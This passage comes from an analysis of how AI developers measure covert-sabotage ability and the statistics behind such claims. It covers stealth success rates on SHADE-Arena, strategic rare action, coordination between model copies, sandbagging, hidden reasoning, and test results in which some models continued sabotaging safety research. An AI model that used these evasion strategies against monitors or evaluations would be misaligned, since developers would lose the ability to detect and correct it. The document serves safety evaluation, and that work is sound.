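If a model with a perfectly tuned rate acted at all, it would be more likely to act once than repeatedly. The conclusion therefore also depends on the model not tuning its rate perfectly. Anthropic says perfect tuning is unlikely and cites tests of this skill. If the model's rate were three times the perfectly tuned rate, it would make a single attempt in only 16% of the cases in which it acted, and the argument would easily hold.

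A model that errs in the other direction, by acting too rarely, gives monitoring less to find when it does act. At a third of the ideal rate, 84% of the cases in which the model acts involve a single attempt. The developer is still better off overall than if the model acted at the ideal rate, because it usually doesn't act at all.

A second attempt doesn't always help the developer. The next table compares harm that becomes permanent after one unnoticed success with harm that the developer can fully undo if it ever catches the model, even on a later attempt. Each cell gives the chance that the harm lasts, at a success rate of 4.5%.

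| Attempts | Permanent harm, q = 90% | Permanent harm, q = 30% | Reversible harm, q = 90% | Reversible harm, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 7.4% | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11% | 0.001% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 13% | Practically zero | 1.4% |

Every further attempt adds to the risk of permanent harm. If the harm is reversible, a second attempt cuts the risk sharply when detection is very good. When detection is moderate, the risk rises at first and falls below its starting point only after several attempts. Anthropic likewise claims a significant layer of defence only "against the threats that we can recover from".

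The calculation would also fail if copies of the model could agree that only one of them would act. Anthropic considers this hard to do unnoticed because monitors or employees read the text in the channels copies could use to share a plan. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of copies over a few days, a person would probably come across it. Three months later, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages in the Hugging Face incident. That happened at a different company and in a test environment, so it doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, but it gives developers a reason to check whether copies act independently.

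### Choosing when to act

A model that could recognise its best opportunities would have a higher p than its average success rate suggests. Anthropic says it has no evaluation specifically for this ability, so it adapted its two side-task tests. It told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only when confident it could finish undetected, instead of requiring it to attempt every one. Anthropic used the version of the model that did best on these tests and repeatedly refined the prompts to raise the model's score on SHADE-Arena.

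Under the most effective prompt, Mythos Preview attempted just one SHADE-Arena task, and about 35% of its attempts at that task were stealth successes. The same prompt also led to fewer attempts on Minimal-LinuxBench, but the success rate of those attempts fell.

A success rate of 35% would change the earlier calculations considerably. Even if overseers caught every failure, the model would have a 35% chance of succeeding once before being caught and a 4% chance of succeeding three times. At a 4.5% success rate, the chance of three successes is about 0.009%.

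The poor result on the second test is a good reason not to assume the model has this skill in general. Anthropic suggests that the SHADE-Arena result was either a coincidence or a sign that a model can judge its chances more easily there. Another possible cause is that the testers had adjusted the prompts to do well on SHADE-Arena, so they may have made part of the choice of task themselves. Anthropic concludes that the model cannot reliably assess good opportunities for covert action, but says the evidence is limited because neither test involves the judgements that its risk pathways would require.

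### Acting at a very low rate

Deliberately acting rarely is the other skill that bears on the repeated-attempt argument. It could also help a model pass an alignment assessment, because deployment involves far more runs than testing. A model that misbehaved once in 10,000 runs would have an 82% chance of showing nothing in 2,000 test runs, yet would misbehave about 100 times in a million deployment runs. Those 100 attempts would be exposed to monitoring, so the strategy works better for evading the assessment than for evading detection in deployment.

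Anthropic tested this skill by asking each model to do something harmless in a coding task, such as using a variable called "foo", with a probability of 1%. It sampled 4,000 responses per setting, so a perfectly calibrated model would perform the action about 40 times in each.

| Help that the testers gave | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obvious source of randomness in the prompt | 19 (0.48%) | 8 (0.20%) | 2 (0.05%) |
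| A suggested method for making a random choice | 14 (0.35%) | 22 (0.55%) | 18 (0.45%) |
| Neither of these (three settings) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No model ever performed the action in the three settings without this help, including one where the coding task varied from sample to sample, as it would in real work. When the prompt supplied the randomness, Mythos Preview did worse than Anthropic had expected. Transcripts showed all three models second-guessing themselves when their chosen method called for the action, and Mythos Preview returned to its original decision less often than the others.

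Anthropic takes the results as evidence that current models could not carry out a "rare action" strategy under realistic conditions. The test was easier than real sabotage in one respect, because the models could reason openly about whether to act, while a covert saboteur would have to hide that reasoning from a monitor. The models may also have held back deliberately, though Anthropic thinks this is unlikely.

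The results support the repeated-attempt argument less directly than they might seem to, because every error in the table is a case where the model acted less often than it aimed to. Suppose a model has 100 opportunities and aims to act on 1% of them, but acts at a rate of 0.48%, as Opus 4.5 did with randomness in the prompt. It then has a 62% chance of never acting, and if it does act, a 78% chance of acting only once. A model whose rate falls to zero never acts. These results are reassuring, but they suggest that a model would fail to carry out its plan, whereas the argument about monitoring depends on the model acting too often.

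### The Subversion Strategy evaluation

Anthropic had previously used the Subversion Strategy evaluation, which tests this kind of timing more directly. It is meant to show whether a model can take a harmful one-time action with "strategic infrequency", rarely enough to avoid detection in pre-release testing but still successfully once deployed. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report includes results from it.

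Anthropic acknowledged in the February 2026 system card that Opus 4.6 was "clearly under-elicited" on this test. The company hoped to develop an alternative but had none ready, so in February the inability argument had little evidence about single, well-timed acts.

Two months later, Anthropic did not include the evaluation among the tests it described for Mythos Preview. The 1% test and the "only when confident" prompts tested some of the same abilities. A single well-timed act would require a model to recognise a rare opportunity, hold back everywhere else and then succeed at a harmful task, and neither test requires all three.

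### Limiting the number of bad actions

Developers might also prevent harm by ensuring that a model can't take enough bad actions to cause it, even if nobody catches those actions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) develops this argument for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

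The developer would train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is correct, a simulated human judge decides between them, and the training rewards the winner. If honesty is the best strategy in this game and training finds that strategy, the agent should give wrong or dishonest answers in at most a small fraction of cases, which Buhl and colleagues call ε. The developer would keep training the agent while it was in use, to stop the error rate from drifting upwards.

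Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of individually bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. In research sabotage, these actions might include faking data or running a misleading experiment. They cautiously assume that every error is as harmful as it could be. The developer must then show that the error rate ε is low enough that an agent taking n actions is very unlikely to make Z errors.

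For example, suppose an agent performs 200 actions in one run with an error rate of 2%, so it averages four errors. If the errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of making at least one, a 37% chance of making at least five and a 0.7% chance of making at least ten. This error rate therefore gives almost no protection if one bad action is enough to cause harm, but fairly good protection if the harm takes ten.

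Each run must also be separate. In the sketch, the agent works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Without the resets, errors could accumulate across runs, and ten of the runs in the example would contain about 40 errors, far more than the ten needed. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate because the same underlying system produces them. They also mention that an agent could commit sabotage through subtly misleading but not technically false statements, which could build up over a long time.

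A bound on the average error rate is not quite enough, either. Across 100 such runs, a 2% rate allows 400 errors. If they are spread evenly, each run has four, which is harmless if Z is ten. But they could also be concentrated in 40 runs, with ten in each. The bound has to hold within every run, or the developer needs some other reason to think the errors won't cluster.

The quantity ε counts wrong or dishonest outputs among everything the agent produces, whatever its motive. SHADE-Arena counts whole runs in which a model was trying to do harm, so a developer couldn't simply substitute its stealth success rate for ε. Like the S^k calculation, the argument offers little protection against harm that a single act could cause. Buhl and colleagues say their sketch works only in "low-stakes" settings, where a few bad actions can do only limited damage, and they doubt that the most dangerous superhuman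 systems will meet that condition.

Z is hard to establish. Buhl and colleagues give no number for it and leave the developer to work out, with expert help, how an attack might unfold. Z could also fall as a model improves, because a more capable agent might need fewer actions to do the same damage. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a developer could make the whole argument today. Nobody yet knows how to confirm that an agent has not deliberately avoided certain strategies during training, and without that confirmation the bound on ε has no firm basis.

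## How much confidence a handful of successes allows

The calculations so far treat the success rate per attempt as known. A developer has to estimate it from a limited number of test attempts, and when the rate is low, the estimate may be based on two or three successes, or none.

### When nothing succeeds

A model that can occasionally succeed at covert sabotage may still fail every attempt in a short test. A test with no successes is therefore evidence that the success rate is low, but not that it is zero. The more attempts the test includes, the lower the rate it can support.

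As before, n independent attempts at a true rate of p all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the harder it becomes to put a clean result down to luck. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

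| Attempts, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 24 | 12% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

A model that never succeeds in 300 attempts could still have a success rate of 1%, which would make at least one success in 1,000 real attempts practically certain. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 attempts with no successes. Keeping the chance of any success over 10,000 real attempts to 5% requires a rate of about 0.0005%, and ruling out a higher rate takes about 600,000 attempts with no successes. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6.

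### When a few attempts succeed

The same reasoning works for small counts. The upper limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the success rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing as few successes as were observed, or fewer. The lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing as many, or more. The rates between these limits are compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

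The UK AI Security Institute tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Opus 5 would continue compromising AI safety research when given records of work in which it had apparently already begun to do so. Anthropic reports that the model actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples, or 0.13%. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from about 0.016% to 0.49%, so its upper limit is about 30 times its lower one.

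This test measured propensity, so the 0.13% can't be compared with a threshold for stealth success. The institute also cautioned that all the models it tested could tell its evaluations from real deployment data when prompted to, and that its tests covered only a limited range of scenarios.

The count is more useful for comparing models. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 each carried on in 0.8% of samples, Claude Mythos Preview in 1.7% and Claude Mythos 5 in 13.6%. If Opus 4.8 also had 1,482 samples, its 0.8% is about 12 cases, with an interval from 0.42% to 1.4% that overlaps slightly with the interval for Opus 5. But if the two models had the same rate, their 14 combined cases would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 12 only about 1.3% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real if the samples were independent.

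### Which interval to use

Many evaluations report a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the observed rate. This interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations, 95% intervals from 100 items contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

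Those simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%. The method can do much worse near zero, where stealth rates lie. At a true rate of 0.5%, 22% of tests with 300 attempts produce no success. The observed rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true rate. The interval therefore misses at least 22% of the time, although its nominal miss rate is 5%.

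The bootstrap has the same fault. In its usual form, the analyst resamples the observed results at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the rate. The analyst does this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the rates. If every observed result is a failure, every resampled set will also contain only failures.

| Method, at 95% | 0 successes in 300 | 2 successes in 1,482 |
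|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.05% to 0.32% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.34% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.26% | 0.04% to 0.49% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 1.22% | 0.016% to 0.49% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.008% to 1.22% | 0.04% to 0.49% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximate formula that works well for small samples. They consider Clopper–Pearson too wide in general. A little extra width is tolerable for a safety threshold, and at these counts all three intervals have nearly the same upper bound, which is the part that matters.

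### Comparing the result with a threshold

A developer's claim that a success rate is below some limit is false only if the true rate is too high, so the appropriate figure is a one-sided upper bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. For 2 successes in 1,482, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.42%. The upper end of an ordinary 95% interval, 0.49%, is a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence, so using it is slightly stricter.

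If a developer compares the observed average success rate with the limit, a model that exceeds the limit is more likely to pass a smaller test. Suppose the limit is 1% and the model's true success rate is 1.5%. Its observed average falls below the limit 17% of the time in a test with 300 attempts, 22% with 100, and 64% with 30. If the developer compares the upper confidence bound with the limit instead, the model passes about 1% of the time with 300 attempts. It can't pass with 100 or 30, because the bound is above 1% even when there are no successes.

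### Runs on the same task

All of these formulas assume independent attempts, but sabotage tests usually run each task many times. Suppose a test has 24 tasks, as in the Opus 5 results, and runs each one 50 times. (Anthropic says only that its number of runs varied.) These are not 1,200 independent trials, because if a model can't do a task, its fiftieth failure adds very little information to the first forty-nine.

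Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same task, which is 0 if they are no more alike than runs on different tasks and 1 if every run on a task ends the same way. With 50 runs per task and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 15.7, so the 1,200 runs carry about as much information as 76 independent ones. If no run succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 4%, compared with 0.25% if all 1,200 runs were treated as independent.

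A correlation of 0.3 is plausible when successes cluster on a few tasks. The hypothetical model from the discussion of repeated attempts succeeded 36% of the time on three of 24 tasks and never on the rest, for an average rate of 4.5%. Its success rates across tasks have a variance of 0.0142. Dividing that by the variance of a single result at the average rate, 0.045 × 0.955, gives a correlation of 0.33.

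| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Effective sample at ρ = 0.3 | Upper bound after no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 65 | 4.5% |
| 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 76 | 3.8% |
| 24 | 500 | 12,000 | 80 | 3.7% |
| 240 | 5 | 1,200 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0.25% |

More runs on the same 24 tasks soon stop helping, because the effective sample can't exceed 24/0.3, or 80. Spreading the same 1,200 runs over ten times as many tasks cuts the bound to about a seventh. Anthropic's earlier Linux test of Mythos Preview was better designed in this respect because it used about 200 different pairs of tasks, although pairs that share a software environment may still resemble each other.

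The design effect describes the spread of an average, so it gives only a rough bound when no attempt has succeeded. A more direct calculation treats each task as one observation. If the model succeeded on none of 24 tasks, then at 95% confidence it could be capable of up to 12% of all such tasks. If it succeeds 36% of the time on the tasks it can do, like the invented model, its average success rate could be as high as 36% of 12%, or about 4%, which agrees with the design effect. If it always succeeds on those tasks, its average could be as high as 12%.

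Clustering doesn't matter if the claim is only about the average rate on those exact 24 tasks, for which 1,200 clean runs support a bound of 0.25%. But a developer cares about opportunities for sabotage in its own systems, and the 24 tasks are a small sample of those. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges, which is an extreme example of a small sample. If those four are treated as a random sample of possible challenges, the result is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0.6% to 81%.

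### Measuring the correlation

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) addressed this problem by recommending clustered standard errors for questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. The calculation takes every pair of results in a group, multiplies their distances from the overall average and adds these products to the usual variance. If results in a group tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, the clustered error can be more than three times the usual one. A design effect of 15.7 would multiply the usual error by about four.

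This correction fails when no attempt has succeeded, because every result then equals the average and all the products are zero. It is also unreliable with few groups. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped tests and found that intervals from both ordinary and clustered standard errors missed the true success rate too often. Only a Bayesian model that let each group have its own success rate was accurate at every size they tried.

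Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation between problems from the same source in two well-known benchmarks. The first benchmark consists of school mathematics problems that a program generates from templates by changing names and numbers. The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. When 100 problems came from only 10 templates, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score 51% of the time. The second benchmark consists of real software faults from 12 code repositories, and the typical correlation within a repository was only about 0.03.

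Neither value carries over to sabotage tests, where the groups are repeated runs of one task, but Qiu's remedy might. A test with few groups gives little information about how much groups differ, so Qiu estimated the correlation from other data and widened the intervals accordingly. For success rates on single attempts, this brought the share of intervals containing the true score back to between 93% and 98%. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the share still fell as low as 76%, so error bars on the risk from repeated attempts may be unreliable even with this correction. A developer could apply the same remedy by taking the correlation from earlier models that succeeded on some tasks and using it for a new model that succeeded on none.

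### The error bars for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's SHADE-Arena chart for Opus 5 has 95% bootstrap intervals "over valid attempts" (those that did not end in a technical error), weighted so that each task counts equally. The wording suggests that Anthropic resamples attempts rather than tasks. If so, the intervals show how much the rate might change if Anthropic ran the same 24 tasks again, but not how much it might change with 24 new tasks.

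Suppose a model succeeds in 18 of 50 runs on each of three tasks and in none of the runs on the other 21, for an average success rate of 4.5%. Resampling the runs within each task gives an interval of about 3.5% to 5.5%. Resampling whole tasks gives a wider interval, 0% to 9%, because some samples contain none of the three tasks where the model succeeded, while others include those tasks six times in total.

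Redrawing runs also treats the 21 tasks with no successes as having a success rate of exactly zero, although 50 failures on a task are consistent with a true rate of almost 6%. This problem could matter more on LinuxArena, where Anthropic again uses bootstrap intervals and Opus 5's stealth success rate is below 1%. An exact or Bayesian interval would be safer there, and readers could calculate one if Anthropic published the number of successes and runs for each task.

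### What the developer believed beforehand

A 95% upper bound of 1% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test would produce this few successes at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%. To give a probability for the rate itself, a developer needs a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test result with a prior (how likely each rate seemed before the test).

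A common kind of prior, the beta distribution, works like a record of imaginary earlier attempts. The uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, counts as one success and one failure. A developer who expects a new model to resemble earlier ones might prefer a prior equivalent to 5 successes and 95 failures. After the test, the developer adds the real successes and failures to the imaginary ones.

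| | Uniform prior (1 success, 1 failure) | Prior based on earlier models (5 successes, 95 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rate before the test | 50% | 5% |
| Expected rate after 0 in 300 | 0.33% | 1.25% |
| 95% upper limit after 0 in 300 | 0.99% | 2.3% |
| Chance that the rate is below 1%, after 0 in 300 | 95% | 37% |
| Chance that the rate is below 1%, after 0 in 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
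| Chance that the rate is below 0.1%, after 0 in 3,000 | 95% | 20% |

After the same 300 clean attempts, one developer would be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, while the other would think it more likely to be above 1%. The first developer's uniform prior gives a much higher expected rate than the other prior before testing but a lower one afterward, because it has the weight of only two attempts and the data soon outweigh it. With 3,000 clean attempts, the two agree that the rate is below 1% but disagree just as sharply about whether it is below 0.1%. When a limit is close to the lowest rate the test can detect, much of the answer depends on the prior.

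Bowyer and colleagues favour broad priors such as the uniform one, so that the test result determines the interval. They warn that a more specific prior can be arbitrary and can introduce bias. This advice is sensible for comparing models on a benchmark, but it is less clearly right for a claim of incapability, because ignoring what earlier models could do makes a clean result look more reassuring. The weakness of the second prior is that the data don't justify counting earlier models as 100 attempts rather than 10 or 1,000. A developer could reasonably report results under both priors, and claim a rate below the limit only if both support it.

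### Forecasting rarer events than the test can show

If the rates that matter are too low to measure by direct testing, a developer can try to extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a test, as Jones and colleagues do. They convert each query's probability p of producing a bad output into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, implies that for many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases, once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher scores.

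Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by a constant factor. If the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 0.01% and the worst in a thousand has 0.1%, −log p has fallen by a quarter. Reducing it by a quarter for each further tenfold increase gives 0.56% for the worst query in ten thousand and 2.1% for the worst in a hundred thousand.

In tests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time across all the test sizes tried. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the worse mistake here because they make a model look safer than it is.

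The method depends on the straight line continuing beyond the data, and a test set may be too small to reach the part of the curve where the line begins. A more basic difficulty for sabotage tests is that fitting ten points requires at least ten tasks with measurable success rates, and Opus 5's stealth successes came from only a few of its 24 tasks.

In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a proxy for the probability of any harmful output, because estimating the latter by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the compute needed by using importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful output by its probability under the original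 model divided by its probability under the altered one.

Suppose the original model produces a harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the altered model does so 10% of the time. Five hundred samples from the original would probably contain no harmful answers, while 500 from the altered model would contain about 50. If those 50 have an average weight of 0.001, the estimate for the original model's rate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. On small open models, Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

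Rewording a question can also greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. For one question, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from less than one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases. A very low rate measured on one fixed set of prompts may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on slightly different prompts.

The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models. It also relies on a judge to recognise harm, and Angell and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade the judge. They tested the method on single answers from models that don't reason at length, but a sabotage attempt takes many steps. Each step has its own probability ratio, and the product of these ratios can vary so widely that a few samples dominate the estimate.

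In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event in stages, without access to the model's weights. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, then the probability of an extreme answer is one in a thousand. A tester can estimate each stage from a modest sample. They used this method to estimate the probability of runaway answers with as few as 200 evaluations. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they state that their results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

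OpenAI has tried to make test conditions more like deployment. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model and checking how it responds. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), treats the resulting rates as forecasts that the developer can check after release. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time.

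According to AlgeriaTech, a news site, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, some were off by a factor of about ten, and the method can't reliably detect behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in 200,000 would take about 600,000 messages without a single case. The paper also calls settings where the model uses tools the hardest to simulate, and those are the settings where an agent would carry out covert sabotage. Checking forecasts against later experience is still valuable, and a developer could do it for any behaviour that its monitoring can detect.

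### Clearing a dangerous model and blocking a safe one

A developer that uses a test to decide whether to claim incapability may clear a model that is too capable or withhold the claim from one that is acceptable. If the test allows no successes, making it longer makes the first error rarer and the second more common. Suppose a true success rate of 1% is dangerous and 0.1% is acceptable. With 100 attempts, the dangerous model passes 37% of the time and the acceptable one fails 10% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, the dangerous model almost never passes, but the acceptable one fails 63% of the time.

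Allowing a few successes as the test grows reduces both errors. Each row below shows the smallest test in which the stated number of successes keeps the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate below 1%.

| Attempts | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 1% rate | Chance of blocking a model with a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 26% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 2.6% |
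| 773 | 3 | 5% | 0.8% |

The developer has to choose a row before testing starts. If it plans 299 attempts but extends the test to 473 after seeing one success, the dangerous model's overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

The statistics don't determine whether 5% is the right risk to accept. Demanding 99% confidence with no successes would take 459 attempts and would block the acceptable model 37% of the time. That may be reasonable, because the developer wouldn't have to abandon a blocked model. It would have to run a larger test, or argue that the model is safe because of its monitoring or its lack of harmful goals. Wrongly clearing a model could leave the company relying on the model being incapable of sabotage when it is capable.

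The table counts independent attempts. If runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the shortest test requires at least 90 different tasks and the longest at least 232, no matter how many times the developer runs each one. Larger samples also don't correct bias. If the model underperforms throughout the test, more attempts only give a more precise estimate of a success rate that is too low.

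## Whether the measured rate is the model's real rate

Suppose a model could succeed at covert sabotage in 20% of attempts but succeeds in only 4% under test conditions. Four successes in 100 attempts give a 95% interval of about 1% to 10%, and 400 successes in 10,000 give 3.6% to 4.4%. Neither interval contains 20%, and running more attempts only makes the estimate of the wrong rate more precise.

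Some errors make the measured rate too low, and others can make it either too low or too high. The table lists the main errors and what Anthropic did about each for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Source of error | Measured rate compared with the real one | Anthropic's response for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that don't bring out the model's best work | Too low | Optimised the prompts |
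| Refusals | Too low | Tested a variant trained to refuse less |
| Sandbagging | Too low | Looked for signs of it, but could not rule it out |
| No training on the test tasks | Too low | Left undone, for reasons it explained |
| A secret written in the prompt | Probably too low | Described a better test, but did not run it |
| Tasks unlike the risk pathways | Too low or too high | Added a test closer to its internal use |
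| A test monitor unlike the real one | Too low if stronger, too high if weaker | Based the test monitor on its internal monitoring |

### Prompts and refusals

A model may score badly because the testers prompted it poorly. Anthropic therefore searched for the SHADE-Arena prompts that produced the most stealth successes, both across all runs and among runs in which Mythos Preview attempted the side task. The search did not significantly raise the overall rate, although one prompt produced the 35% success rate on a single task described earlier.

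Refusals can make the measured rate too low, because a model that declines a side task counts as failing it even if it could have succeeded. Suppose a model refuses 6 of 24 tasks and averages 4% across all 24. If it could succeed half the time on the six it refused, its real average would be 16.5%. If it would have failed all six anyway, its real average would still be 4%.

Mythos Preview refused more often than the comparison models on some tasks, including those involving weapons or disabling monitoring. Anthropic found that prompts that reduced these refusals did not improve stealth, and that no model it tested succeeded stealthily on the tasks Mythos Preview refused. A "helpful-only" variant, which is not trained to decline harmful requests, did slightly worse than the ordinary model on SHADE-Arena and about the same on Minimal-LinuxBench. Refusals therefore probably did not cause the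 tests to understate the model's ability by much.

From these results, Anthropic concluded that the measured rates were close to the model's "prompt-elicited ceiling", the most that better prompting could achieve. Finding any substantially greater ability would take fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), which Anthropic had not tried.

### Tasks and monitors unlike the real ones

Anthropic acknowledges that none of its tests contains the specific tasks its risk pathways require, such as secretly copying a model's weights or undermining safety research. The real tasks could be harder than the test tasks. Copying weights, for instance, means getting past security measures that a simulated office doesn't have. The real tasks could also be easier, since deliberately doing slightly worse research requires very little hidden work. The same 4% might therefore be too high for one pathway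 and too low for another.

The error from the monitor is easier to reduce, because a developer can test with the same monitor it uses in deployment. Anthropic did roughly this when it changed its test monitor in April 2026. The two monitors match only until the company next changes its monitoring, and a mismatch can have a large effect, as the results from two monitors on the Linux test showed.

### A secret written in the prompt

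A side-task test puts the model's secret in its instructions, whereas a model with a hidden goal of its own would have no such text in its prompt. Anthropic says this may make its tests "unrealistically challenging", because a model is more likely to leak information that is in its prompt.

Anthropic reports in the system card that models behave somewhat more suspiciously when the side-task instruction is present, even in runs where they don't attempt the side task. The instruction itself therefore seems to cause some of the monitor's suspicion, which would lower the measured stealth success rate.

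The prompt also helps the model by specifying the harmful act and warning that a monitor is watching. A model acting on its own goal would have to find an opportunity, choose an act and recognise the danger of detection, probably without reasoning about this where a monitor could read it. Anthropic's concern is plausible, but the size of the error is unknown, and some of the prompt's help biases the measured rate in the opposite direction.

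The hidden-scratchpad condition, a deliberate upper bound, estimates how often the model would succeed if its written reasoning never gave it away, either because the secret was no longer in the prompt or because the model had become better at controlling what it writes. Hiding the scratchpad raised Claude Opus 4's success rate from 0% to 26%.

The hidden-scratchpad rate is an upper bound only with respect to leaked reasoning. It will also be too low if the prompts are poor or the model is deliberately underperforming.

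### Training a model for the test

Testers often fine-tune a model on a task to find out how well it can do. For covert sabotage, the obvious method would be to let the model attempt side tasks, have a monitor score each attempt, and reward those that succeed without raising suspicion. Anthropic believes that simple versions of this, in which the monitor can read the model's reasoning, would produce "unrealistic overperformance". The model would get practice against the monitor that a deployed model wouldn't have had, so its score would exceed what the deployed model could do.

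Training a model against the monitor can create ability as well as reveal it, so the trained model's success rate should not be treated as the untrained model's real rate. A low rate after training could still be useful. If the trained model succeeded only 5% of the time, a developer could be much more confident that the untrained model was not hiding a rate of 20%. If the trained model succeeded 60% of the time, the developer would learn little, because it couldn't tell how much of that ability the training had created.

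Some older evidence is reassuring. In 2025, Anthropic fine-tuned Opus 4 on SHADE-Arena at a small scale and could not get competent performance. Light fine-tuning of slightly earlier models on similar tasks had not brought practically significant improvements either. However, those models were much less capable than Mythos Preview, and a larger training effort might have succeeded.

Anthropic thinks it would be informative to train the secret into the model, for instance as a hidden goal, instead of writing it in the prompt. Testers could then observe the model doing realistic work, with no instructions about a side task. This would avoid the problem of having the secret in the prompt and make sandbagging less likely, because nothing in the prompt would look artificial. However, a model might pursue an implanted goal differently from one that arose by accident.

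### The case against sandbagging

To sandbag, a model needs a reason to fail and a way to recognise the test. Anthropic accepts that Mythos Preview can probably recognise its side-task tests as evaluations. It also accepts that a model with dangerous goals might see an advantage in being caught, since a poor score supports the claim that it is harmless. A mathematics test gives a model much less reason to fail.

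Anthropic nevertheless considers sandbagging unlikely. Side-task results improved by a plausible amount from one generation of models to the next, including from earlier models to Mythos Preview. To fake this, Mythos Preview would have had to choose a believable score and produce it across many separate runs. Anthropic doubts that the model could do this, especially without writing down any reasoning about it.

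The trend is weaker evidence than it first appears. When their reasoning was visible, Opus 4.6 scored 0–3% and Mythos Preview scored 4–5%. A score of 8% would also have looked like a plausible improvement, so a model hiding a much higher rate would not have needed very precise control over its score to avoid looking odd.

The argument about visible reasoning is stronger, but Anthropic acknowledges its limits. The company has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is a complete account of how the model reached its answer. It claims only that if a topic doesn't appear in the text, the model is probably not reasoning about it in a long series of steps.

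An experiment in the system card supports that claim. Anthropic trained two copies of the base version of Mythos Preview, one on the model's original reasoning about mathematics problems and one on paraphrases of it. Paraphrasing would have removed most of any code hidden in the choice of words or punctuation. The two copies performed about equally well, so the useful content was probably in the plain meaning of the reasoning.

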